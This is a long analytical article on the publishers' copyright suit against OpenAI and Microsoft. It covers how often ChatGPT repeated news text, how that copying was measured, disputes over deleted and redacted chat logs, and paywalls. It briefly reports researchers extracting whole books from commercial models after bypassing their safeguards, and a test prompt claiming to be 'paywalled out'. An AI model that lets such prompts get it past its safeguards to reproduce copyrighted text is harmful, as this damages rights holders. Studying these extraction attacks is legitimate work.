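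Some of the evidence about outputs concerns Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, rather than ChatGPT. Microsoft told the court that Copilot had reproduced book passages 24 times in 8.2 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. OpenAI's count for news articles in ChatGPT was also 24, but this is a coincidence. Microsoft's rate is about 0.0003%, roughly four times the rate that OpenAI's expert reported for books in ChatGPT. Both rates are tiny, and the difference may come from how each company searched or which books it looked for.

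Microsoft puts more weight on the news publishers' freedom to keep their websites out of its products. MLex quotes Microsoft as saying that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and have no evidence that anyone used its products in place of their articles. OpenAI makes a similar argument about Browse, but Microsoft needs it more immediately because the publishers asked for summary judgment on grounding and outputs against Microsoft alone. Even a very low rate of word-for-word copying would not answer the grounding part of that request.

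## How often ChatGPT repeated news articles

OpenAI's expert found 24 matches in the sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in every 830,000. The publishers' experts ran their own searches and, according to OpenAI, also found very few. All of these counts come from programs that compare text, so they depend heavily on how the experts defined a match.

### How text matching works

OpenAI proposed n-gram matching for the sample. In this method, a program cuts a text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. Suppose a news story opens with this invented sentence: "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after a federal jury convicted her of taking bribes from a property developer." With three-word sequences, the 18 words produce 16 sequences, starting with "the mayor resigned", "mayor resigned on" and "resigned on Tuesday". The program does the same to ChatGPT's answers and looks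 for sequences that appear in both.

It normally ignores punctuation, so that a stray comma doesn't hide a match. When the Times and the Daily News compared their articles with the defendants' copies, they also removed quotations, according to PPC Land. This makes sense for news, because many newspapers can print the same remarks by a senator without having written them.

Whoever runs the search also has to choose a minimum length for matching text. The phrase "did not immediately respond to a request for comment" is nine words long and appears in many unrelated articles. With about 10.8 million articles to compare against, a nine-word minimum would flag many conversations in which nobody copied anything. A 50-word minimum would avoid that but, according to OpenAI's figures, would have found no matches to news articles.

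Small changes also make copying harder to detect. If ChatGPT repeated the sentence about the mayor but wrote "court" instead of "jury", the longest unbroken run would fall from 18 words to nine, and a search for 16 words in a row would miss it. But 13 of the 16 three-word sequences (81%) would still match, so a search that measures overall overlap could catch it. Engineers call searches that tolerate such changes "fuzzy".

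The publishers used both kinds of test to decide which articles to include in their September 2026 motion. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News seek judgment only on articles for which at least 80% of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. Ziff Davis compares individual words instead. It counts a copy as exact if 95% of the words in one text appear in the other. For a revised version, 80% is enough if the two texts also have a "Jaccard similarity" above 50%. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words the texts have in common, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. This condition helps exclude very long documents, which contain most of the words in a short article by chance but have a low Jaccard similarity to it.

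These rules test whether OpenAI and Microsoft held copies of whole articles, and they would be far too strict for chats. A 43-word passage from an 800-word article passes the 16-word test, but it contains only about 5% of the article's three-word sequences. An expert looking for regurgitation needs a rule that detects a single copied passage in an otherwise original answer.

Such a rule will miss a good paraphrase. "Following her conviction for accepting a developer's bribes, the mayor stepped down on Tuesday" tells almost the same story as the invented sentence but shares no three-word sequence with it. A program that compares meanings might catch the paraphrase, but it would probably also flag every other newspaper's report of the resignation.

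De-identification may also have hidden some copied wording. News articles contain many names, and when OpenAI's redaction tool removes one from a chat log, it interrupts a run of matching words just as a changed word does. The News Plaintiffs told the court that the redactions still in the sample had hampered their searches.

OpenAI describes its 24 news matches as "verbatim", but in its motion in the book cases it counts "verbatim or near-verbatim" matches. If the expert applied a stricter rule to news, the news count leaves out near-copies, which the book count includes.

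### The counts in OpenAI's motion

OpenAI reports one rate from its own expert and four from the publishers' experts. The last two columns of the table show how many matches each rate would give in the sample of 20 million conversations and in a larger collection of 108 million.

| Whose expert | Reported rate | Matches in 20 million | Matches in 108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 | 130 |
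| The Times and the Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 9 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2 |

The experts for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting must have divided by a number larger than 20 million conversations. Out of 20 million, The Intercept's rate would mean 0.4 of a match, which is impossible. The Center's rate equals neither one match in 20 million (0.000005%) nor two (0.00001%).

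The most likely base is 108 million, apparently the 20 million sample plus the 88 million older logs. OpenAI uses that figure elsewhere in the motion for the number of conversations covered by the parties' opening expert reports. With that base, two matches give The Intercept's rate and nine give the Center's.

The rates could also be shares of answers rather than conversations, since a conversation can contain many answers. In its motion in the book cases, OpenAI says the 20 million logs contain 95 million answers. Two matches among those answers would also round to The Intercept's rate, and eight would give the Center's.

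The Times and the Daily News almost certainly used the smaller sample. Their rate would mean 119 matches in 108 million conversations, but OpenAI says the parties' opening reports identified only 68 alleged instances in total. Ziff Davis's rate is consistent with either sample.

OpenAI presents the publishers' results as a range, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%, which is slightly misleading because each expert seems to have looked mainly for their own client's articles. The Intercept is a small newsroom, while the Times alone has 6,030,928 articles in the case, so their rates were bound to differ. Adding the four rates gives an estimate of how often ChatGPT repeated any of the publishers' articles. The total is 0.00014%, slightly above the 0.00012% that OpenAI's expert found for all the publishers. The counts are too small for this difference to be meaningful, but the close agreement makes a large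 error in OpenAI's own count less likely, at least for word-for-word copying.

The 68 instances in 108 million conversations are about 0.6 per million, half the rate in the 20 million sample. If the 68 include OpenAI's 24, at most 44 came from the other 88 million conversations, or 0.5 per million. According to the News Plaintiffs, the older collections contain no grounding, so copied text there must have come from the model's training or from the user. The higher rate in the 20 million sample could mean that ChatGPT took some of the matching text from web pages it had just fetched. But the rates are hard to compare, because the 68 combine the findings of several experts who may have used different search rules, which could also explain the gap.

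OpenAI's expert also reviewed the 68 instances and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. OpenAI cites this to answer the claim that it concealed infringement by removing authors' names and copyright notices. But if the source was obvious because the user had named the article or pasted in part of it, then some of these people were probably trying to get the article, as the publishers say users do, though this would be only a few dozen people.

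OpenAI says the longest matches were 29 and 43 words, apparently from two separate analyses. Forty-three words is about two sentences, or 5% of an 800-word article. Some of the shorter matches may not be long or original enough for copyright to protect, so the number of infringing answers could be lower than the number of matches.

For comparison, OpenAI's expert searched the same 20 million logs in the book cases and found 14 matches to the authors' books, a rate of 0.00007%. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The authors' side found 31 matches in the 108 million conversations. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this as "virtually no examples of real-world outputs matching their works".

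But the authors' case covers only 212 books, while the news case covers about 10.8 million articles. That works out to roughly one match for every 15 books and one for every 450,000 articles. Books are much longer, which explains part of the gap but far from all of it. The rest is probably due to repetition in the training data, since other websites quote bestselling novels much more often than old news reports about council meetings.

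### Rare, and thousands of times

Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations is a rate of 1.2 per million. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8 to 1.8 per million, assuming the sample was representative and the search found every match.

At a rate of 1.2 matches per million conversations, someone who had ten ChatGPT conversations a day could expect to see one match in about 230 years.

At the same rate, every ten billion ChatGPT conversations would contain about 12,000 matches, with a likely range of 8,000 to 18,000. Wang put OpenAI's stored logs in the tens of billions, so the total number of matches is probably in the tens of thousands. Both sides can therefore be right, OpenAI in saying that regurgitation is extremely rare and the publishers in saying that ChatGPT has repeated their articles thousands of times.

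The rate would stay low even if the search had missed a lot. If it found only one in ten of the passages that ChatGPT copied word for word, the true rate would be 12 per million conversations, or 120,000 in ten billion. To reach one conversation in a thousand, the search would have to have missed more than 800 matches for every one it found. That is very unlikely for exact copies but much more plausible for paraphrases, which a search like this would not find.

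The publishers' early estimate is equivalent to 200 to 1,200 connected conversations in the sample. If it was about right, between 2% and 12% of those conversations contained a verbatim match. The others may have included summaries, links, questions about an article or answers based on fetched pages, but the match count does not distinguish between these.

### Tests that asked for the articles

The experts also ran experiments with prompts they wrote themselves. These show what a model can produce when someone asks about a particular article, even if few people do.

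In the first of two studies, OpenAI's expert randomly chose 710 of the publishers' articles and prompted the models about them. OpenAI says none of the more than 68,000 answers contained regurgitated text.

This is good evidence that asking about an article does not normally get a person its text. If something never happens in a given number of tries, a common rule of thumb is that its highest plausible rate is three divided by that number. For 68,000 answers, this is about one in 23,000. But the answers covered only 710 articles, roughly 96 answers for each, and a model that has not memorised an article won't repeat it however often someone asks. If the rule is applied to articles instead of answers, up to about 0.4% of articles could be repeatable, which would be as many as 45,000 in a collection of 10.8 million.

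In the second study, the expert tried to make the models repeat news articles. He took 19 articles, one from each outlet in the case, and submitted more than 9,400 prompts, or nearly 500 per article. The models reproduced an average of 2.3% of each article's content, or about 18 words of an 800-word article.

An average over 19 articles doesn't show how the repeated text was distributed among them. Each article could have yielded a phrase or two, or one could have yielded 44% of its text and the other 18 nothing, which would worry that article's owner much more. The sample is also too small to support many conclusions about the other 10.8 million.

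The publishers' experiments were far larger. According to OpenAI, experts for the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, GPT models not available to the public, and settings available only through the API. They got the models to repeat parts of less than 2.6% of those publishers' articles and, on average, less than 4.4% of each affected article.

OpenAI offers these percentages as proof of how little its models can reproduce, and it compares the second with a figure from the Google Books case. The first could still represent a large number of articles that the models partly memorised. For the Times's 6,030,928 articles alone, 2.6% would be about 157,000, though the real number may be lower because OpenAI says "less than".

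The 2.6% is also calculated from a total that includes articles the models weren't trained on, which they can't recite from memory. PPC Land reports that OpenAI, citing the publishers' own experts, argues that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles went into training. If the proportion is similar for these three publishers, the share of trained-on articles that the models partly repeated could be as high as 4.5%.

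An article's age probably matters too. More than 95% of the Times's articles in the case appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. Most of these older articles will have been copied or quoted by few other websites. The share that ChatGPT repeated may well be much higher among recent, widely quoted articles, which readers are more likely to ask about, than across the whole archive.

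The authors' experiment on books shows that percentages can mislead. Their expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied a passage from a book and asked the model to continue it. The longest unbroken passage the model reproduced was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the book, but it is longer than most newspaper articles. A model that can repeat that much text could in principle repeat a whole news story, if it had memorised one as thoroughly.

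Like Exhibit J, these results are better evidence of what the models memorised than of what ordinary users received. Microsoft calls such overlap "an incidental, unintended byproduct" of training and says it takes elaborate prompting to bring out. The log counts are consistent with that, but they can't show whether the text is hard to get or people don't ask for it.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI had been measuring regurgitation before the Times sued. The News Plaintiffs say that staff on an internal effort called Project Giraffe collected tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations, including the set of 78 million, which was complete by June 2023. The staff also built tools to search the training data for the publishers' articles, then kept only the Times content with a "likelihood of regurgitation" above a threshold. According to the publishers, the project also ran tests it called evaluations,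 some of them in 2024.

A score for each article would show which articles a model is likely to repeat, which neither the logs nor the experts' averages can show. It would also help explain why there are so few matches. If OpenAI gave high scores to many articles and users still received only a handful of passages, the filter and the training to refuse requests for article text probably prevented some of the copying. If it gave high scores to very few, there was little for them to block.

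The public version of the publishers' motion blacks out the results. OpenAI told the court that the analysis was meant to answer a different question from the publishers', but acknowledged that the two questions were closely related.

### Independent research

Academic studies of ordinary use report much higher figures, mainly because they count differently. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave popular chatbots innocuous tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and compared the answers with a large collection of web text. For some types of task, up to 15% of what the models wrote overlapped with text already online. What people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less.

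This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 0.00012%. Aerni and colleagues counted any match of at least 50 characters, or about eight or nine words, against text from all over the internet. At that length, many matches are stock phrases of the "request for comment" kind. They also measured the share of text that matched, whereas OpenAI's figure is a share of conversations and covers only the publishers' articles. A chatbot can often produce short fragments of other people's writing yet almost never repeat a recognisable passage from the Times. But the study undermines any broader claim that everything a model writes is new, because the models reused existing wording more than people did.

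In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to get whole books out of four companies' commercial models, in some cases after bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter book, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and stopped after about 4%.

That gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim that its safeguards work, since there is no obvious reason why its model would have been trained on Harry Potter less often than the other models. But GPT-4.1 is newer than the models in the lawsuit, which run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and few news articles are copied nearly as widely as Harry Potter. The study is better evidence about how companies' safeguards compare than about how much of the Times an older model could reproduce.

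## Whether the 20 million logs are a fair sample

The match rates from the sample of 20 million conversations describe ChatGPT in general only if the sample resembles the billions of conversations that nobody examined. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs told the court that it does not. They accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations, replacing about a tenth of those the plaintiffs had picked for the sample, and concealing for two years that it could search its logs.

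OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false", O'Brien and Noveck reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). Wang gave both sides until 17 July to propose a schedule for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported. The public version of the motion blacks out many of the figures and most of the supporting testimony, so outsiders can only partly check the accusations.

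### Conversations deleted before sampling

A company facing a lawsuit has to suspend routine deletion of anything that may be evidence. The publishers say this duty began to cover OpenAI's chat logs in December 2023, when the Times sued. In a letter the following month, the Times asked OpenAI to keep any output that repeated or summarised training material.

OpenAI stores new conversations in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The News Plaintiffs say it compressed tens of billions of logs, on at least 24 occasions, after the Times sued. They say it also destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or had held with ChatGPT's history turned off. OpenAI has told them what share of all conversations it deleted, but the number is redacted in the public version of the motion.

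The publishers complain about both compression and deletion, but only deletion can bias the sample. OpenAI decompressed millions of conversations to build the sample, so their objection to compression concerns cost and delay. Deleted conversations could not be selected, so the sample can represent only the conversations that people left in their accounts.

The surviving logs may not be typical. Someone who used ChatGPT to read a subscriber-only article might have used a temporary chat, or deleted the conversation on hearing about the lawsuit. But people also delete chats about their health or their marriage, and if most deleted chats were like that, news could be more common in the surviving logs than in the lost ones. Users decided which conversations to delete, so OpenAI is unlikely to have picked out the damaging ones. It is accused of letting them disappear when it had a duty to keep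 them.

The publishers asked Wang to intervene in January 2025. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation* reports that she instead asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted to delete.

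On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the log data it would otherwise delete from then on. The order came too late to protect many of the conversations the sample was meant to represent, which took place no later than November 2024. Users had already had between about six months and two and a half years to delete them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that the demand set "a bad precedent" and that the company was appealing. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI says on its website that it fought the demand and "restored our users' control over their private chats".

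The publishers say OpenAI considered obeying the order, decided that doing so would be hard, and took no steps to comply. They cite testimony by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf, but the public version of the motion blacks out his key words. OpenAI's claim that it "restored" users' control suggests otherwise, since it would have had nothing to restore if it had kept deleting chats as before. Wang was still undecided in February 2026, when she referred at a hearing to an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

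### The conversations OpenAI replaced

The publishers say they carefully chose conversations from OpenAI's list in August 2025 to represent ChatGPT conversations as a whole. By the time OpenAI produced the logs, more than a million of the chosen conversations, about 5%, no longer existed, so OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times* reports that OpenAI was by then keeping the sampled content separately under a legal hold, but the hold could not restore conversations that were already gone.

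The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than two million logs, or 10% of the sample, with others "of its own choosing". These numbers look slightly inflated. The processing error accounts for 3.7% of the sample, not the 5% the publishers give in one passage, and the total reaches two million only if deletions accounted for nearly 1.3 million. In an earlier letter to Wang, the publishers also accused OpenAI of substituting "millions of conversations", according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*.

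Replacing missing records would bias the sample if those records contained more of the publishers' text than their replacements. Replacement alone does not ruin a sample, and pollsters do it when people don't answer the phone.

To calculate how different the lost conversations would have to be, suppose that OpenAI did replace two million conversations, that the other 18 million matched at the rate its expert reported (24 in 20 million), and that the lost ones matched more often.

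| How often the two million lost conversations matched, compared with the rest | Matches in the original 20 million | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 24 | 1 in 830,000 |
| 10 times as often | 46 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 100 times as often | 262 | 1 in 76,000 |
| About 825 times as often | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the lost conversations had matched ten times as often as the others, the overall match rate would only have about doubled. About one in 1,000 of the lost conversations would have needed to contain copied text for the original sample to reach one match in 10,000.

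There is little reason to think that losing some conversations after the publishers picked them skewed the sample. The conversations were already between nine months and almost three years old. A person who deleted one in the following weeks was more likely to be clearing out an old account than hiding a news article, although publicity about the case may have prompted some deletions. A processing error could have removed conversations more selectively, but only if it was related to what they contained.

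The older collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations offer a partial check, because OpenAI put them together for its own purposes and the August 2025 selection did not affect them. The experts appear to have found matches at a lower rate in these older logs than in the sample. The rate should have been much higher if the sample showed little copying only because OpenAI had replaced the tenth of it with the most copying, so the replacements probably explain little of OpenAI's low count of word-for-word copying.

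### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation works because the replaced conversations were at most a tenth of the sample. It does not cover conversations that users had deleted before August 2025, which were never on the list.

Deleted conversations may have been a much larger share of the total. About 5% of the chosen conversations disappeared in the four months or less before OpenAI produced the sample. At that rate, at least 14% of all conversations would disappear in a year, and users had more than two years to delete some of those from the sample period. The actual rate probably varied a lot, since many people delete a chat soon after finishing it and others never do.

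If a quarter of all conversations had been deleted before sampling, and those had matched 100 times as often as the rest, the true match rate would be about 26 times the measured rate, but still only one in about 32,000 conversations. Both inputs are invented, though, and the real values can't be calculated from the surviving logs. The older collections don't resolve this either, because nobody has shown publicly how OpenAI chose the conversations in them or whether it included chats that users later deleted.

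The News Plaintiffs say the deletions and substitutions left too few grounded conversations in the sample. Readers can't check this arithmetic either, because the public version of the motion redacts the share of grounded conversations that remained. It also redacts the conclusion of the plaintiffs' expert, who discussed the issue at some length, and Monaco's explanation for the processing error.

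A processing error could plausibly have this effect. Grounded conversations contain search queries and text from web pages as well as prompts and answers, so a program built for simpler records might fail on them more often. If OpenAI then drew replacements from all conversations, most of the replacements would be ungrounded. Nothing public confirms that this happened.

The replacement could matter a great deal, because the replaced conversations might have been a small part of the sample but a large part of the grounded ones. If the publishers' original selection included one million grounded conversations, and 500,000 of those were among the 731,402 that OpenAI replaced, the sample would have lost half its evidence about grounding even though less than 4% of it changed. The count of word-for-word matches might hardly have changed.

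The publishers could not easily make up such a loss from other sources. The older collections have no grounded conversations, and the only alternative mentioned in the motion is material OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026, after the main period for gathering evidence had ended.

### Nineteen billion redactions

The version of the sample that OpenAI handed over on 15 December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million and asked how each could contain over a thousand redactions. Her figures give an average of more than 1,200 per log. She may have been counting only logs that contained a redaction, since the average over the full 20 million would be about 950.

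The 19 billion redactions average roughly 200 for each of the sample's 95 million answers. Many must be in users' prompts or in technical fields, but redactions at that density would still break up most runs of copied words.

OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool and "augmented" it, and called the redactions "intentionally robust". Judge Wang called the number "mind boggling" and said the extra layers had made the data "unusable", after OpenAI had fought for months over whether to provide it. Her remarks at the hearing were not a formal finding of misconduct, but they are among the few parts of the publishers' complaint that don't depend on the publishers' own account.

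Some of this has an innocent explanation. OpenAI was telling its users that the handover threatened their privacy, and a tool that hid too little could have exposed someone's medical history to opposing lawyers, so OpenAI had reason to hide too much rather than too little. But the December version hid so much that the publishers could not test the sample, and the fuller version of January 2026 came only a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence.

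The publishers also question why de-identification was so difficult. In an August 2025 declaration, Monaco told the court that 20 million records was far more than he had ever put through the tool. He estimated that the job would take one engineer three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time. The News Plaintiffs point out that OpenAI already had 78 million conversations from which it had removed personal details by June 2023.

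The publishers' names and web domains still hidden in the January version probably affect the evidence on grounding more than they affect the count of copied passages. A fuzzy search can find a copied passage even if a name is missing from it, but without the address of a fetched page, the expert may not be able to tell whose article ChatGPT retrieved.

### Project Giraffe

The most serious accusation in the motion concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. OpenAI describes the project as an effort to stop its models from inadvertently repeating copyrighted works, according to New York Daily News' *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections’* (2026).

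The publishers say the work began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and led to a filter that could block copied text. Staff searched the training data, tested for regurgitation, and built a tool that removed personal details from conversations. They ran some of the tests in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to complain about the use of its articles.

A company that wants to prevent regurgitation needs to measure it, so the existence of Project Giraffe fits OpenAI's claim that it regards copying as a fault. The publishers object to what OpenAI told them and the court while it had these tools. Its statements became more specific over time:

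- In September 2024 it told Wang that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently.
- In February 2025 it said the Giraffe tool that the publishers had identified did not do what they were asking for.
- In March 2025 it said it had no existing tool that could search for the publishers' "intellectual property".
- In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism that could search "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and would need to design one.
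- In June 2025, when the publishers asked about a dataset that they believed contained a regurgitation analysis of real conversations, OpenAI replied that their belief was "mistaken".

The News Plaintiffs say Monaco contradicted OpenAI's position when he testified in April 2026. In their motion, they set his testimony beside the earlier statements, but the public version blacks out his answers. According to the publishers' summary, which is still readable, OpenAI could search its output logs and had collected more than 80 million of them with personal details removed.

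They give three examples of OpenAI searching conversations. The Project Giraffe tests are the most damaging, because they involved large collections of ChatGPT logs and came before the May 2025 declaration. OpenAI also searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples, which shows that it could look for known passages when this suited its defence, but not that it could look for millions of articles at once. The third search, of the 30-day tables, is weak evidence that Monaco was wrong at the time, because Wang appears to have ordered it after Monaco signed the declaration.

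OpenAI's statements may be literally true if they referred to the whole archive, since searching 78 million prepared conversations differs from decompressing and searching tens of billions. The publishers call this kind of distinction "semantic gamesmanship", and it does not account for every statement. Monaco's declaration covered any large dataset of output logs, and 78 million conversations is a large dataset by any ordinary standard. Unless the blacked-out testimony qualifies it further, that declaration is hard to reconcile with what the publishers describe.

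Concealment would also have affected the sample's size. OpenAI opposed the publishers' request for 120 million conversations partly because each additional record would cost more to process. If OpenAI already had tools that worked on tens of millions, the publishers might have insisted on more than 20 million had they known. A larger sample would have given a more precise rate, but it would have had the same gaps where users had deleted conversations.

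### The 88 million older logs

The publishers first questioned Monaco under oath on 27 and 28 January 2026, and three days later they asked Wang to order OpenAI to hand over the 78 million conversations. OpenAI objected that the set was incomplete, unrepresentative and irrelevant. It also argued that the conversations came from the same body of data as the sample of 20 million logs, so they would add nothing.

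Wang disagreed, and in March she ordered OpenAI to produce both the 78 million and the 10 million conversations, after agreeing with the publishers on how to protect users' privacy. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) also quotes her finding that Monaco "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that objections during his questioning had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" it. She put off a decision on sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported.

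In April she ordered him to answer questions for another three and a half hours. The Daily News reported that she again put off deciding on sanctions until she saw how he answered, and warned that she might impose fines or recommend treating some of his answers as admissions.

The older logs are valuable because they predate OpenAI's filter. In a May 2025 memorandum, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had created filters and blocks that discouraged them from gathering proof of infringement, according to MLex's *News outlets file unsealed allegations that OpenAI discouraged evidence collection* (2025). If so, OpenAI was making its product both less likely to infringe and harder to investigate, possibly with the same filter.

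In May 2026 the publishers asked whether a dataset used in the Project Giraffe tests was the same set of 78 million conversations that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce. OpenAI said that it was, and that the publishers had had access to it since April 2025 on the computer where they inspected training data.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs already had access to these conversations during the months it argued that handing them over would violate users' privacy. This weakens its privacy argument, but it also means the publishers can no longer say that OpenAI withheld the set entirely. Access was of limited use to them, though, because they did not know what the set was. They suspect that OpenAI either forgot it was there or hid it on purpose.

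Earlier disclosure would not have removed the need for a sample, though the publishers say the months they spent negotiating one may have been unnecessary because OpenAI could search its logs all along. The set of 78 million logs stops by June 2023 and could not have shown how ChatGPT used live news, so the publishers would still have needed logs from the following year and a half.

### The sanctions the publishers want

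The motion followed at least 14 others, along with 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. The News Plaintiffs ask the court to:

1. bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample for any purpose;
2. find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" grounding on and regurgitation of their articles;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
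4. tell the jury about these findings and that they are binding;
5. make OpenAI pay the legal fees, expert fees and other costs of obtaining the evidence.

They also want the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They seek nothing from Microsoft, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), a Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The book authors said they would file a separate motion about lost evidence.

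The federal rules set different tests for these penalties. If a party disobeys an order, a judge can exclude evidence or treat a disputed fact as proved, and the publishers cite decisions in which negligence was enough. The judge considers how wilful the disobedience was, how long it lasted, whether the party had been warned, and whether a lighter penalty would work. If a party loses electronic records that it should have kept, the judge can order only what is needed to cure the harm. But if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may tell jurors to assume that they were unfavourable to that party.

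To prove intent, the publishers point to OpenAI's deletion of conversations together with its denial that it could search them first. In early 2025 they wanted OpenAI to search each month's conversations before deleting or compressing them. OpenAI said it lacked the technology, and the conversations were lost. If the court finds that OpenAI knew this was untrue, it could reasonably infer intent. If OpenAI honestly believed that its Giraffe tools could not do the job, the same events suggest that it followed its usual storage policy for too long.

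OpenAI responded in mid-August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI regards its conduct as routine in a heavily contested case. Arguing about sample sizes and compressing old data can fairly be called routine, but not making 19 billion redactions or losing conversations that the other side had already selected.

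The two sides also disagree about an earlier loss of data. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from a computer used to inspect the training data. OpenAI says that a settings change the Times requested wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, that the Times had been using the drive incorrectly, and that it only had to rerun its searches.

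The publishers' request to exclude the sample relies on a case in which Russian television broadcasters accused other companies of showing their channels without permission. The broadcasters withheld a key computer file for more than two years, and the court barred them from using it. The case supports barring OpenAI from using evidence that it delayed and altered, but it gives much less support for a finding that the evidence would have shown systematic copying.

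Such a finding on regurgitation would also conflict with the low rates that the publishers' own experts reported. Copying could have been common only if the lost conversations were very different from the surviving ones. The request is easier to defend for grounding, because the alleged damage to the sample mainly affects grounding and no one can estimate its size from the public record.

Exclusion alone would still hurt OpenAI. An order barring it from using the sample "for any purpose" would keep it from citing its count of 24 matches, and probably the rates that the publishers' experts calculated from the same conversations. OpenAI could instead rely on the prompting experiments and on the 88 million older logs, which it had told Wang were irrelevant and useless to the case.

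## What the logs show about paywalls and live web browsing

The dispute over paywalls involves three separate claims, and the chat logs are good evidence for only one of them:

- Readers asked ChatGPT for subscriber-only articles and got the text.
- OpenAI or Microsoft collected subscriber-only articles with a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically.
- OpenAI's training data contained subscriber-only articles.

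Ziff Davis has little stake in any of them, because it does not typically use paywalls, as Stein noted in *Opinion & Order* (2025).

### Readers, crawlers and training data

A log can prove that a user asked for an article and show what ChatGPT answered. Noire TV Network's *OpenAI Claims New York Times Hired Someone To ‘Hack’ ChatGPT* (2024) describes a test that the Times included in its complaint. The Times asked ChatGPT for the first paragraph of "Snow Fall", its feature about an avalanche, and told it, "I'm being paywalled out". The same request from an ordinary user would be strong evidence that people used ChatGPT to avoid paying.

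If a user gets an article from ChatGPT, the model could have memorised it in training, fetched the page from the Times, or found a copy that somebody else had posted. A log shows which of these happened only if it records the pages ChatGPT requested.

The publishers need the companies' own records to prove that crawlers collected subscriber-only articles. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports their allegation that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". If the quotation is accurate, somebody senior at OpenAI knew of a way past the paywall, but it does not prove that OpenAI used the method or how many articles it got that way. Bloomberg Law reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of Brockman's journal, which may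 contain more about what he knew.

The publishers also allege that between 2019 and 2022 Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its search engine, Bing. They say Microsoft then ran a crawler for OpenAI and told staff to keep it secret. The index was code-named Project Taxi and the crawler Project Mango. Much of this would have happened before ChatGPT existed, so no chat log could record it. The public version of the brief redacts the number of pages the crawler copied.

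Some websites send the full text of subscriber-only articles to every visitor and rely on a script to hide it from people who haven't paid. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl, the public web archive that OpenAI trained on, captures paywalled articles because its crawler never runs that script.

The training datasets are the best evidence of what they contained. OpenAI could also have obtained articles without going through a paywall. According to PPC Land, it got more than 1.8 million Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text for language research. The licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development. If OpenAI used those articles to build a commercial product, the publishers' complaint would be about the licence rather than the paywall.

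### How ChatGPT grounds an answer

OpenAI compares grounding to a person looking something up online. Neither side has publicly described the format of the logs in full, so the last column of the table relies partly on their arguments about what the logs contain.

| Step | What happens | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user asks "when does MoMA open today" | The question, after de-identification |
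| Search query | ChatGPT rewrites it as "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026" | What ChatGPT searched for, including any newspaper it named |
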